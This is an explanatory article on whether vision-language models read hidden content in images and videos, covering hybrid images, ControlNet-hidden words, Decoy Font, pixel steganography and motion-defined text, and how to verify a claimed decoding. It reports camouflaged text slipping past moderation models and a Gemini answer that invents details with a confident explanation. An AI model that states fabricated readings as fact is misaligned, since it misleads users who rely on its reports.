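# Whether vision models perceive hidden content in images, and how to verify a claimed decoding

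## What does it mean to hide content in an image, and what does a vision model receive?

A person gives an AI model a still picture that looks like television static and asks what text it contains. After several minutes, the model answers "written in Ghost Font". Did it find those words in the picture, or did they come from somewhere else?

Hidden content is text or a pattern in an image that some readers miss, whether they are people or vision-language models. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Every way of hiding content needs a carrier, the property of the image that holds the content. The carrier can be broad shading, tiny changes to the pixels, or motion between the frames of a video. Ghost Font, the July 2026 video effect behind the static in the example, uses motion.

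### Three kinds of hidden content

Some hidden content is designed for people to read and models to miss. One example is Mixfont's *Decoy Font*, a typeface that prints two letters in the same space, one as a thin outline and the other as a blurred dark mass behind it. In the sample described in *Decoy is an ambigious font that "hides" from AI* (Dugnutt, 2026), the outlines spell SORRY ROBOT and the blur spells HAPPY HUMAN. A person who squints or steps back can read the blurred words. The outlined words are a decoy, an easier message meant to keep a reader from looking further. Mixfont, which makes a font generator, shows ChatGPT and Gemini 3.5 reading the decoy and missing the blurred words, but Dugnutt adds that casual tests by users of the forum Hacker News suggest the font doesn't work very well. Whether a given model misses the hidden message therefore has to be tested.

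Other content is accessible to models but not to people. For example, if a white page has a background brightness of 255, the maximum in an ordinary image file, and letters at brightness 253, a person sees a blank page. The pixel values still change abruptly at the edge of each letter, and a model that receives those values could in principle detect the change. Adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to alter a model's output, also belong to this category.

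Neither people nor models can read some hidden content until someone applies a procedure to extract it. In the standard example, a sender overwrites the last binary digit of each pixel with part of a message. A computer stores a pixel's brightness as eight binary digits, and flipping the last one changes the brightness by a single step out of 255, which nobody notices. A grey picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 1,048,576 of these last digits, enough for 131,072 characters, or about 20,000 words of English. The receiver runs a short program that collects the digits in order and groups them into eights.

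These labels depend on the reader and the conditions, so the same image can belong to different classes. People who view Decoy Font up close can't read its blurred message either. A model that can write and run programs can apply the last-digit procedure by itself, if it tries that approach.

### From the file to the answer

Suppose someone uploads a colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the picture contains a little over three million numbers. Four things happen to these numbers before the model produces an answer.

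The service may shrink the picture before the model receives it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lets the caller choose how much detail to keep: "low" fits the picture within 512 by 512 pixels, "high" allows a larger but still limited size, and "original" keeps the picture's size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. By default, GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-5.6 models keep the original size, while the older GPT-5.4 applies the "high" limit. Anthropic's limits depend on the model instead. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and earlier ones up to 1,568, with a cap on the total area as well.

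Next the service cuts the picture into square patches, which serve roughly the same role for images as words or pieces of words do for text. OpenAI's patches are 32 pixels on a side, so the example is divided into 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 patches. Each patch also contains 1,024 pixels. Anthropic's patches are 28 pixels on a side, which gives 37 rows of 37, or 1,369 patches. Since 1,024 is not a multiple of 28, Claude's pipeline adds an empty strip along the right and bottom edges, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains.

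The model's vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe what each patch contains in the context of the patches around it. In many models, a small projection layer converts these vectors into the form that the language part of the model accepts.

Finally, the language model receives the vectors and the user's question and generates the answer. It never receives the pixels. In a design called late fusion, the encoder finishes its work before the question plays any role. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this design may cause many errors on simple shapes. If this is right, telling such a model to look harder at the background cannot make the encoder process the image again. It can only change how the language model uses the vectors it already has.

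### What resizing removes

At "low" detail, the same picture shrinks to 512 by 512 pixels, and its 1,024 patches become 256. Each new pixel replaces a block of four old ones. If the resizing averages neighbouring pixels, as common methods do, a checkerboard of single black and white pixels turns flat grey, and a message hidden in the last binary digits is permanently lost. A letter 12 pixels tall shrinks to 6, which is about the height at which print becomes illegible to anyone.

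The table works out other cases from the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

| Image supplied | Model and setting | Size after resizing | Patches | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | GPT-6 Astra, original | 1024 × 1024 | 1,024 | 100% |
| 1024 × 1024 | GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 × 512 | 256 | 25% |
| 2048 × 2048 | GPT-6 Astra, original | 2048 × 2048 | 4,096 | 100% |
| 2048 × 2048 | GPT-6 Astra, high | 1600 × 1600 | 2,500 | 61% |
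| 1920 × 1080 | Claude 4.7 and later | 1920 × 1080 | 2,691 | 100% |
| 1920 × 1080 | earlier Claude models | 1456 × 819 | 1,560 | 58% |
| 6000 × 6000 | GPT-5.6, high | 1600 × 1600 | 2,500 | 7% |

The 1920 by 1080 rows show the size of an ordinary screenshot, which many people use to test hidden images. Two versions of Claude can receive different pixels from the same screenshot. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*. At its original size, that picture would need 35,344 patches, over the limit of 30,000, and the service would reject it. Anthropic also offers a setting that makes Claude's service return an error instead of shrinking an image.

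Lowering the image detail setting can make a model's answers less accurate. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, ran five of them on 1,730 exam-style questions with images, once at low detail and once at the default. All five did worse at low detail, but by different amounts. In OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 fell from 79.0% correct to 65.2%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash fell only from 80.1% to 77.9%. This is a vendor's own test, and it used exam questions rather than hidden messages, but the losses varied enough that a result for one model at one setting is a poor guide to other models or settings.

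Some of what a user uploads never reaches the model. Anthropic passes on only the first frame of an animation, and OpenAI accepts only non-animated GIFs, so a model said to have read a GIF saw a still image. Neither company's models receive an image's metadata. OpenAI's models don't receive the file name either, so a name like "hello-human.png" can't reveal the hidden message to them. OpenAI also blocks CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so a refusal to read a similar-looking picture may result from that rule rather than an inability to read it.

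### Spatial frequency

For some carriers, hidden content is easier to find in a smaller image because of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Fine detail, such as a thin line or a grain of noise, is high frequency, while a broad shadow is low frequency.

The pixel grid limits how fine a pattern an image can hold. One full cycle of dark and light takes at least two pixels, so an image 1,024 pixels wide can hold at most 512 cycles across. Shrinking it to 512 pixels lowers the limit to 256. Finer detail then either averages out to grey or, if the image is resized carelessly, turns into coarse stripes that were not in the original, an effect called aliasing. At 64 pixels wide, the limit is 32 cycles. That is still enough for a short word in broad shading, which needs perhaps two or three cycles per letter, and the thin outlines that competed with the word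 have largely disappeared.

Mixfont describes Decoy Font as placing the decoy in the high frequencies and the message in the low ones. Squinting and stepping back both blur the image on the retina, which removes the high frequencies first. Resizing the image can do the same for a model. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tested eleven models on 112 pictures with words or objects hidden in the broad shading of a scene. Asked directly at full size, no model recognised more than about 5% of either the words or the objects. After the researchers shrank the pictures, every model recognised more than 90%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but shrinking an image still removes its high frequencies.

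The best sizes in that work were between 32 and 128 pixels, but Anthropic warns that Claude may hallucinate on images under 200 pixels. Shrinking an image to reveal a coarse message may therefore also make hallucination more likely. A correct answer from a shrunken image is stronger evidence if the same model reports no message in a shrunken image that has none.

### Direct reading and tool-assisted decoding

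Many products let a model view an image more than once. With a code tool, the model can write a program that opens the image file and crops it, enlarges a corner, blurs it or raises the contrast, and can then view the result. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* describes this as an option that developers switch on, and advises leaving it off when a single pass is enough.

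In direct reading, the model reports hidden content from the image as supplied, without running code or image tools. In tool-assisted decoding, it runs code or image operations to recover the content, then reads the result. A program that opens the file can work on the stored pixels before any shrinking for the encoder, and may also have access to metadata that the encoder never receives. For last-digit messages, the program can print the text outright, in which case the vision encoder contributes nothing.

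This matters for claims about vision and for designers of fonts meant to keep machines out, though it may not matter to someone who wants to know what a product can do. Mixfont concedes that models with coding abilities may get past Decoy Font.

### Four meanings of "perceives"

The claim that a model perceives hidden content can mean at least four things, each of which requires different evidence. People who disagree about a particular image are often defending different meanings of the claim.

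The weakest is that the information survives in the encoder's output. A linear probe tests this. A researcher leaves the encoder unchanged, collects its vectors for many images, and trains a very simple classifier to tell from the vectors alone which images contain the content. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the vectors contain the information. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues did this with two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5, on two simple tasks, judging whether two circles overlap and counting how many times two lines cross. The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time, and they did just as well on vectors taken after the projection layer. The complete models, answering in words, were right between 33% and 84% of the time, depending on the model and the task, where guessing would give 33% on the lines and 50% on the circles. The encoder had passed on the necessary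 information, but the language part failed to turn it into a correct answer.

That gap is striking, but it was measured on small models from 2024 using shapes, and hidden text could behave differently. The method also requires access to the vectors, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because a simple classifier can miss what a more complex one would detect.

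Hidden content can also change a model's answers without the model ever mentioning it. To test for this, a tester makes pairs of images by the same process that differ only in the hidden message, which is missing from one of them (the blank control). The tester then runs the model many times on both and checks whether the answers differ more between the two images than between repeated runs on the same image. For example, a model might answer that an image contains no text, but pick the hidden word from four options 60% of the time, when chance would give 25%. The message has changed the model's behaviour, but we wouldn't say that the model had read it. Adversarial perturbations usually affect models in this way.

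When people say that a model can see a message, most mean direct reading. To show direct reading, the model must report the exact words with all tools off, on messages it could not have guessed. The last condition is easy to neglect. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that when Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted pictures of six or more overlapping circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, most likely because the Olympic logo has five overlapping circles. The same habit would have produced a perfect score on pictures that did have five circles. Random strings of letters or randomly drawn words guard against this, but a product's default slogan does not, because the model could guess it.

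When a model uses tools to decode an image, the evidence is the record of what it ran. The log should contain the code and the processed image, and anyone who runs the same code on the same file should get an image in which an independent reader can easily read the words. If the processed image is still unclear and only the model reports seeing words in it, the code has added no evidence, and the claim rests on the model's direct reading of the processed image.

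None of the four guarantees any of the others, except that a genuine direct reading implies that the information survived the encoder. Tool-assisted decoding doesn't imply that the encoder preserved the information in the original image. Popular Science reports that Ghost Font files contain the words "written in Ghost Font" as a static decoy, so the model that gave that answer at the start may have correctly read something in the picture without finding the message that the sender typed. The answer alone also doesn't show whether the model read the words directly or ran code for several minutes to get them.

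## Can models read still images that people read by squinting or stepping back?

Models from 2025 could almost never read these images at full size, but they read nearly all of them once researchers shrank the images. Reports from 2026 are more mixed, and in some of them a hint from the user was enough for the model to read the image.

### How coarse shading holds a word

A hybrid image adds the low spatial frequencies of one picture, which carry its broad shading, to the high frequencies of another, which carry its outlines and texture. The best-known example looks like Albert Einstein up close and Marilyn Monroe from across a room. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combine the frequencies below 15% of the maximum from one photograph of 448 by 448 pixels with the remaining frequencies from another. The maximum for 448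 pixels is 224 cycles, so the coarse picture has at most about 34 cycles of dark and light across its width.

Stepping back works because the eye has a resolution limit too, very roughly 50 cycles per degree of the visual field. A hybrid image 20 centimetres wide might have outlines at 200 cycles across its width and a blurred word at 10. From 1.15 metres, the image spans 10 degrees, so the outlines are at 20 cycles per degree and look sharp. From 5.7 metres, it spans only 2 degrees, which puts the outlines at 100 cycles per degree, well past the limit, and they fade into grey. The word is then at 5 cycles per degree, which is easy to see.

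The other common method uses an image generator. The maker draws a word in thick black letters on white and writes a description of an unrelated scene, such as a busy street at sunset. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps to produce the scene, while an add-on called ControlNet pushes each step toward the drawing's pattern of light and dark. In the finished street, awnings, shadows and pedestrians form the dark shapes of the letters, which have no outlines of their own. A weight sets how hard ControlNet pushes, and the usable range is narrow. Li, Cai and Wang made the pictures for the SemVink study this way and found that people couldn't see the hidden content at weights below 1.2 and that the scenes looked unnatural above 1.4.

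### What shrinking does to the picture

Suppose the street scene is 1,024 pixels wide, its letter strokes are 100 pixels thick, and its texture (bricks, leaves, windows) has grains about 4 pixels across. Shrinking it to 64 pixels wide replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with its average value. The strokes are now about 6 pixels thick, which is enough to keep the letters legible. Each new pixel averages about 16 grains of texture, so most of the differences between grains cancel out.

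Suppose the background has an average brightness of 140 and the strokes 110, and single grains vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 60. At full size, the difference between strokes and background is 30, half the standard deviation. Averaging 16 independent grains divides the standard deviation by the square root of 16, so it drops to 15. The difference stays at 30 and is now twice the standard deviation. Real bricks and windows are less random than this, so the gain will differ from scene to scene, but averaging still makes the word stand out more.

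### HC-Bench

HC-Bench, a benchmark built by Li, Cai and Wang, has 56 images that hide a word and 56 that hide an object. Half of the words are in Latin letters, and nearly all the rest are in Chinese characters. Some words are common, like "dog", and others are rare and therefore hard to guess, like "saccharine". The objects come from seven classes, including buildings, food and vehicles. A language model wrote the scene descriptions, and Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated the images, which measure between 512 and 1,440 pixels on a side.

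Li, Cai and Wang report 112 images in this benchmark, both in the conference proceedings and on their slides. JohnnyZeppelin's *HC-Bench* release contains 221 files: the same 112 images, 56 ordinary pictures of the hidden objects, and 53 further scenes. A figure of over 1,200 images also circulates, but it appears to be a mistake.

The researchers tested eleven models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the small open model LLaVA-1.5-7B. They first asked a direct question, such as whether the image contained any other hidden content. If that failed, they named the answer and asked whether it was there. They also tried telling the models to adjust the contrast and zoom in or out, and tried showing them worked examples, each containing an original picture, its shrunken copy and the solution. Answers had to match hidden words exactly but only had to give the general category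 of hidden objects. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of pictures and gives the range across models.

| What the model received | Words read, out of 56 | Objects recognised, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, direct question | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Full size, then a hint naming the answer | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| Full size, told to adjust contrast and zoom | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
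| Full size, with worked examples | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels | 51 to 56 | 51 to 56 |

Li, Cai and Wang report 0 to 5.36% for all the full-size conditions, but their table lists Mistral at 10.71% on hinted objects. Their headline figure of more than 99% after shrinking is also a little high, since the eleven models average 97% on words.

I'd expect the hint to have helped far more than it did, because models tend to agree with leading questions.

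Here the models mostly answered that the word was not in the picture, even when the question spelled it out, so the lack of a hint about what to look for can't have been the main obstacle.

The study has no blank controls. This matters little for the words, since nobody would guess "saccharine" by luck. It matters more for the objects, because "a face" was an acceptable answer and a blurry scene can resemble a face by accident.

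The choice of 32 to 128 pixels is based on a single picture, which hid the words "New York". All five models tested on it at several sizes read the words within that range, and none did above it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Qwen2-VL also read them below 32 pixels.

### Why shrinking helps

Li, Cai and Wang argue that the model misses the hidden word because repeated background vectors draw its attention away. They counted near-identical vectors in the encoder's output and found about 1,000 for a full-size picture and about 10 for a shrunken one.

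This count is weak evidence because a small picture produces few vectors of any kind. With patches 14 pixels wide, a picture 1,024 pixels wide gives about 5,300 vectors, and one 64 pixels wide gives 25 at most. Since 25 vectors can't contain a thousand repeats, the count would have fallen whether or not repetition was the cause.

LLaVA-1.5, one of the eleven models, separates the two explanations because its standard form rescales every image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches. A 64-pixel picture therefore reaches the encoder as an enlarged blur, in as many patches as the full-size version. LLaVA still went from 0 words to 51 and from 0 objects to 55, so the loss of fine detail seems to have been enough to produce the improvement in that model.

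This casts some doubt on the idea that shrinking works and blurring doesn't. SemVink includes a failed "squint" test, but it didn't involve blurring. The test lowered the brightness and raised the contrast of the "New York" picture. SemVink also tried edge detection, colour segmentation and evening out the contrast. Almost every attempt failed, as we should expect, because darkening a picture leaves its fine detail in place, and edge detection keeps the outlines but discards the shading that forms the word. The obvious next experiment is to blur the picture. That should work on models like LLaVA, but it might work less well on models that keep a picture near its original size, because each patch of a large blurred picture shows only a fragment of one stroke.

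Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* that shrinking also helped with similar scenes. Adding random noise to the full-size picture helped too, at least for words formed by the layout of a scene. Noise disrupts fine texture but leaves broad shading mostly intact and doesn't reduce the number of patches, so this result also favours competition from fine detail as the cause. However, the researchers chose their pictures partly by comparing how well text-recognition software read the full-size and shrunken copies, which is likely to favour shrinking.

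### How people compare

Li, Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether models that moderate social media would miss abuse that users can see. Their benchmark, CamHarmTI, has more than 4,500 posts in which a picture hides one word of a harmful sentence. They hid the words in three ways and tested twelve models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

| How the picture holds the word | People | Models |
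|---|---|---|
| Objects such as seashells form the letters | 97.00% | 28.8 to 90.6% |
| The layout of a scene forms the letters | 95.75% | 0 to 2.1% |
| The letters are slightly darker areas of the picture | 98.25% | about 2 to 9% |

Most of the models read the same text almost perfectly in black on white. They also coped fairly well with seashells, so odd-looking letters aren't the problem. Accuracy collapsed only where shading alone carried the word. (The abstract credits ChatGPT-4o with the 2.1%. In the results table, that score belongs to LLaVA-1.5-7B, and ChatGPT-4o has 0.3%.)

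The human scores come from four people who knew the pictures contained words and were looking for them. Another 114 people, who weren't told about the words, judged whether six posts were harmful. They were right 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of picture and the screen. On the darkened letters, phone users scored 89% and desktop users 68%. Only 17 people used a desktop, so the gap is uncertain, but it fits the rest of the evidence because a phone shows the picture smaller.

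Some images that people can read and models can't don't depend on coarse shading. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 100 Chinese idioms, cut the characters in two and joined halves of different characters. For English, they took 100 eight-letter words, printed the first four letters in red and the last four in green, and laid one half over the other, so that "hard" and "ware" occupied the same space. Ten people read everything correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best model score on the Chinese idioms, 5.2%, and GPT-5 had the best on the English words, 20%. Shrinking the images shouldn't help here, since both halves of a word have the same spatial frequencies.

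Those scores probably understate what the models could do in 2025. The English prompts told the models to answer without explanation or thinking. The more detailed prompt also wrongly described the two halves, which were overlaid in different colours, as "diagonally fused". A short program that separates the red and green channels should pull the halves apart, so the test measures direct reading and is weak evidence of what a model with a code tool could do. Difficulty varied widely by word. No model read "hardware", but they read "keyboard" correctly in 55.6% of attempts.

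*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) introduced IllusionBench, a set of generated scenes in which ControlNet arranges a medieval village or a field of sand dunes into the shape of another object. Human annotators recognised the shapes easily, but the models of the time struggled. A year later, HC-Bench used much the same method to hide words.

### Does the encoder lose the word?

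A model could miss a hidden word because its image encoder doesn't pass the word to the language component, or because the language component receives it but doesn't use it.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the loss happens early. Encoders learn by matching pictures with text, so on this view they keep what is easy to put into words and drop precise shapes and positions. The argument has a formal version. Let ε_enc be the gap between the encoder's output and an ideal description of the picture for the task, and let ε_proj be what disappears when the projection layer converts that output for the language model. Then

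error ≤ L × (ε_enc + ε_proj)

where L is a constant that depends on the task. This is only an upper limit, so a large loss permits a large error without proving that one occurs. The stronger part of the argument is simpler. If two pictures with different hidden words produce the same vectors, no amount of reasoning afterwards can tell them apart. But whether that happens is something to measure.

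Fu, Bonnen and colleagues measured this in *Hidden in plain sight* (2025, not the 2024 paper with a similar title), using six visual tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. The complete models scored close to chance, while a direct readout of their encoders did far better. Fu and colleagues then probed the vectors at each layer and found accuracy similar to the encoder's, so the information survived through every layer. When they trained one component at a time, training the language part produced the largest gain. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues' earlier probes on circles and lines had similar results. *VLMs Need Words* (April 2026) offers a possible reason.

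*VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models matched familiar things that have names much better than unfamiliar ones, even when the models' vectors held enough detail to match both. The models seem to turn the picture into labels and then work with the labels.

None of these tasks involves a hidden word, but the closest evidence on hidden words also points to the encoder. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained only the encoders of two small models, using 500 pictures of each type. On words formed by the layout of a scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 0.51% to 89.33%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2.06% to 68.13%. Training only the early layers of Qwen's encoder did almost as well as training all of it. The pictures also print the harmful sentence with the hidden word missing, so a model could try to guess the word, but before this training the models had the same sentence and almost always failed.

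So the language part could already report such words once the encoder supplied them in a usable form. This doesn't prove that the original vectors contained no trace of the word. Someone would have to test that by probing the vectors, or by training the language part alone to see whether it catches up.

In November 2026, Gavrikov and colleagues tested people and open models on hybrid images that contained objects instead of words. Each image came with a list of sixteen possible answers, two of which were correct, one for the coarse layer and one for the fine layer. People chose the coarse object 79.5% of the time, and the four models with full results chose it between 42% and 60% of the time. The models' scores are far higher than the near-zero scores on HC-Bench, perhaps because the list included the right answer and because the fine layer of a hybrid interferes less than a complete street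 scene.

The researchers also tried to steer the models. Asking explicitly for the coarse object raised the four models' scores only to between 57% and 68%, and adding worked examples barely changed the results. Prompting had little effect on some features, and probes showed that several of these were hard to recover from the encoder's vectors. The researchers then kept the encoder's weights fixed and fed it a few learned vectors alongside the image patches. With these, the models picked the intended layer of the image in 87% to 99% of cases, a range that includes results from a similar test with foreground and background objects.

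If a few extra inputs can bring out the coarse picture, the encoder must be able to pick it up from the pixels. By default, the encoder seems to pass on too little of that picture for a prompt to help. That would also explain why telling the models in HC-Bench to zoom out didn't help, while shrinking the images let them read almost all of the hidden content.

### Decoy Font and the models of 2026

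Most of the scores so far are for models from 2025 or earlier. The broadest newer test is *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026). Across twelve kinds of picture, eleven models averaged 18.68% and the best reached 29.69%, while seven people averaged 66.43% on a sample. The same models recognised 78.39% of ordinary animal photographs. These averages don't measure hidden-word reading alone, because only 508 of the 2,813 test pictures have words or phrases hidden in generated scenes. The others include mirrored text, abstract portraits and animals drawn in typed symbols.

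In 2013, before any of these models existed, the designer Sang Mun publicised ZXX, a typeface designed to defeat the text-recognition software of the day. It disguises letters with camouflage patterns, noise and crossing-out. The letters remain large and visible under the clutter, so a current model should be able to read them easily.

Mixfont's Decoy Font, from July 2026, is a typeface that works as a hybrid image. Among the failures Mixfont published, Gemini 3.5 answered "BINGE SHOWS" to one sample even with its thinking mode on, and ChatGPT misread a screenshot of a whole sentence in the font. Mixfont chose these few examples, and it expects some models to find the hidden letters with basic prompting.

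Users who tried the samples that month reported mixed results. With a plain question, models often returned only the outlined decoy. When one user added that there was a second hidden text, GPT-5.6 answered "HAPPY HUMAN", Gemini got part of it and Claude missed it. GPT-5.5 found "DAY DREAM" behind "PAY BILLS" when asked to look closely. The small open model Gemma E4B read the outlines at first, but read the blurred word after a user shrank the picture to 150 by 150 pixels. The Gemma result is what would be expected from the 2025 experiments.

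The successes with a hint are harder to interpret because hints had almost no effect in HC-Bench. Either the newer models are better at this, Decoy Font is easier to read than a generated scene, or the models had help from image tools or a web search. A search could have helped, since the sample phrases were already online and GPT-5.6 named the font in its answer.

Even a mostly correct answer can include made-up details. When asked to read both messages in the "PAY BILLS" sample, Gemini reported the second as "DAY DREAMS". It explained which letters turned into which and said the two messages shared the final S. But Decoy Font pairs every letter with exactly one decoy, so both messages must have the same length, and "DAY DREAMS" is one letter too long.

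## Can models read text that exists only in motion, and does a single frame contain it?

Models have failed almost completely when researchers showed them the frames of motion-defined text and asked for the word. However, users report that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable recovered messages from Ghost Font videos by writing programs. If the designer is careful, a single frame contains no information about the message, so no reader can recover it from that frame.

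### How motion holds a word

A video can hide a word using two sheets of random dots, one visible through the letters and the other everywhere else. The sheets slide in opposite directions while the outlines of the letters stay still. People see the word at once when the video plays and lose it when the video stops, because the visual system groups things that move together, which psychologists call common fate.

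The rows below show 16 cells from an imaginary video, with # for a dark cell and a full stop for a light one. A letter stroke covers cells 7 to 11. Between the two frames, the dots in the stroke move one cell to the right and all the other dots move one cell to the left.

```
Letter stroke                         ^ ^ ^ ^ ^
Frame 1                   # . . # # . # # . # # # . # . .
Frame 2                   . . # # . # . # # . # . # . . #
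Frame 2, moved right        . . # # . # . # # . # . # . .
Differs from frame 1                    x x   x
```

Neither frame alone shows the stroke. Comparing them cell by cell doesn't reveal it, since 11 of the 16 cells change, 3 inside the stroke and 8 outside it. But if we move frame 2 one cell to the right, which undoes the background's motion, every background cell matches frame 1 and the only differences are in the stroke. Two stroke cells also match by chance, so a real video needs many dots in each stroke.

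### What one frame can contain

Let M be the message and X a single frame. Suppose that every possible frame is equally probable whichever message the maker typed:

P(X = x | M = m) = P(X = x) for every frame x and every message m.

Bayes' rule then gives

P(M = m | X = x) = P(M = m).

The mutual information between the frame and the message is zero, so seeing the frame doesn't improve the odds of guessing the message. If the message is four random capital letters, even the best possible reader has a 1 in 456,976 chance of guessing it, with or without the frame. A bigger model, more reasoning time, or a program that sharpens or filters the frame can't improve those odds, because anything computed from the frame alone is also unrelated to the message.

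The two sheets meet this condition if every dot is an independent coin flip with the same odds, not necessarily even, on both sheets. Each cell of the frame is then a flip with those odds, whichever sheet it comes from.

The argument no longer holds with two frames. If a patch of 10 by 10 cells belongs to the background, all 100 cells agree between the frames once we undo the background's motion. If the patch lies inside a letter and the coin is fair, the chance that all 100 agree is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. So each frame can carry no information about the word even though the pair determines all of it. Cryptographers use the same logic in the one-time pad, where the coded text and the key are each random and give the message only together.

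A frame that looks like noise may still contain information about the message. A frame may also show a legible decoy and contain no information about the message, provided the decoy is the same for every message. The argument covers only single frames, so it doesn't apply to the readings some users report from a grid, which is one still image containing many frames.

### Where real frames leak

The simplest way to break the condition is to give the letters and background different dot densities. If dark dots fill 50% of the background and 48% of the letters, few people would notice the difference. But in a word that covers 10,000 cells, the share of dark cells varies by chance with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the gap is four standard deviations. The letters are then very faint, coarse shading, which blurring or shrinking the frame would help bring out.

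The edges of a letter can also reveal it in a single frame. The letter's border cuts off round dots that slide across it, and the line of cut dots traces the outline.

A subtler leak appears in the published pseudocode for SpookyBench, a set of 451 noise videos that *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduced to test whether models can read motion alone. The dots are squares 1, 2 or 3 pixels wide, and the pseudocode slides the letter sheet and the background sheet the same distance in opposite directions. If 3-pixel squares move one pixel per frame, then after one step the background squares start on pixel rows 1, 4 and 7, and the letter squares start on rows 2, 5 and 8. A program could read the word from that one frame by mapping where the squares start, even though a person would see only static. One-pixel squares don't have this problem, and neither do two-pixel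 squares, since the sheets are always an even number of pixels apart.

SpookyBench also includes moving scenes, whose single frames leak information in a different way. These scenes use a single sheet of dots, part of which slides while the rest stays still. The same strip of dots can therefore appear twice in one frame, in its original place and in its new one. A program that searches for repeats would find where the moving region borders the still one.

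The effect of video compression is harder to predict. Common formats save space by copying blocks from neighbouring frames and storing how far each block moved. This works well in the middle of a letter but badly at its edge, where one block contains dots moving in two directions. A frame taken from a compressed video may therefore be slightly smeared along the letter's edges, even if the original frame was not.

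A generator could also leak messages if it used the same two sheets for every video, because anyone with a frame from a different message could use it as the missing second frame. Inspecting a single frame would not reveal this leak.

### SpookyBench

SpookyBench has 210 videos of words, 184 of object silhouettes and 57 of moving scenes. The average video lasts about seven seconds. Six people watched all of them and identified 98.9% of the words, 98.2% of the objects and 94.3% of the scenes.

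The 29 models in the results table, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0% in every category. They failed even though the prompts said that the text was visible only through changes over time, and a second version gave steps for finding regions that move in opposite directions. Upadhyay and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the answers, with allowance for synonyms and partial matches, and the scores stayed at zero, so strict marking doesn't explain the result.

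Models often receive only a few frames from each second of video, so the researchers checked whether sparse sampling explained the failure. Three people watched 120 of the videos at different frame rates. On words they scored 95.8% at 20 or 30 frames per second, 35.8% at 10, and nothing at 1. The four models in this test scored 0% at every rate up to 30. (A program need not share the human limit. Since the sheets slide steadily, two frames a second apart still determine the word for a program that tries enough shifts.)

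In the most informative experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues did the frame comparison for the models. They ran a standard program for optical flow, which estimates how far and in which direction each part of a picture has moved, and drew the boundaries between differently moving regions on top of the noise. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0% to 56% on words and from 0% to 83% on objects. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, rose from 0% to 51% and 71%. Both models stayed below 4% on the moving scenes, where limbs and wheels move in several directions at once and the boundaries come out in fragments. The models could read about half of the words once the frames had been compared for them, so most of the original failure lay in comparing the frames.

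Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture prevents them from making that comparison. They trained two small models on up to 1,100 such videos, and both still scored 0% on new ones. In an appendix, they describe an easier task that required no reading. They made 500 videos with hidden content and 500 from the same noise without it, then trained V-JEPA 2, which processes video clips, and DINOv3, which processes single images, to tell them apart. Both ended up near 50% accuracy, which is chance level. The training loss settled close to 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss of a classifier that always assigns each class a 50% probability.

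This experiment supports the architectural conclusion less than it seems to. DINOv3 handles each frame separately and averages the results, so by the zero-information argument, it should fail. V-JEPA 2 processes frames together, but the researchers first shrank the clips from 960 by 540 pixels to 256 by 256. That merged about eight original pixels into each new one, and because the dots were only one to three pixels wide, it may have removed much of the motion. After 80 rounds of training on 100 videos, V-JEPA 2 also classified only 52.3% of those videos correctly. Large networks can usually memorise a hundred examples, even with arbitrary labels, so there was probably a problem with the model's inputs or training settings.

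In a third result from the appendix, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0% on the same yes-or-no task. Blind guessing would give about 50%, so the model most likely gave no usable answers.

The classifier results also don't show whether a single frame contains any signal of the text. The classifiers failed on 64-frame clips that certainly contained a signal, so they could just as easily have missed one in a single frame.

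Some machine vision models, however, can see shapes defined only by motion. *Object segmentation from common fate* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, 2024) tested a model based on how the brain's cortex is thought to process motion, using filters that respond to patterns moving at a particular speed in a particular direction. With no training on random dots, the model picked out moving shapes in them far better than any of the modern optical-flow networks in the comparison.

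### Later models

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced the newest direct test, a CAPTCHA benchmark called MVCAP-Bench. The level easiest to compare with SpookyBench has 200 three-second videos, each hiding a four-character string in dots that drift against the background. The model picks from six answers. Thirty people tried a sample of 20 videos and got every one right.

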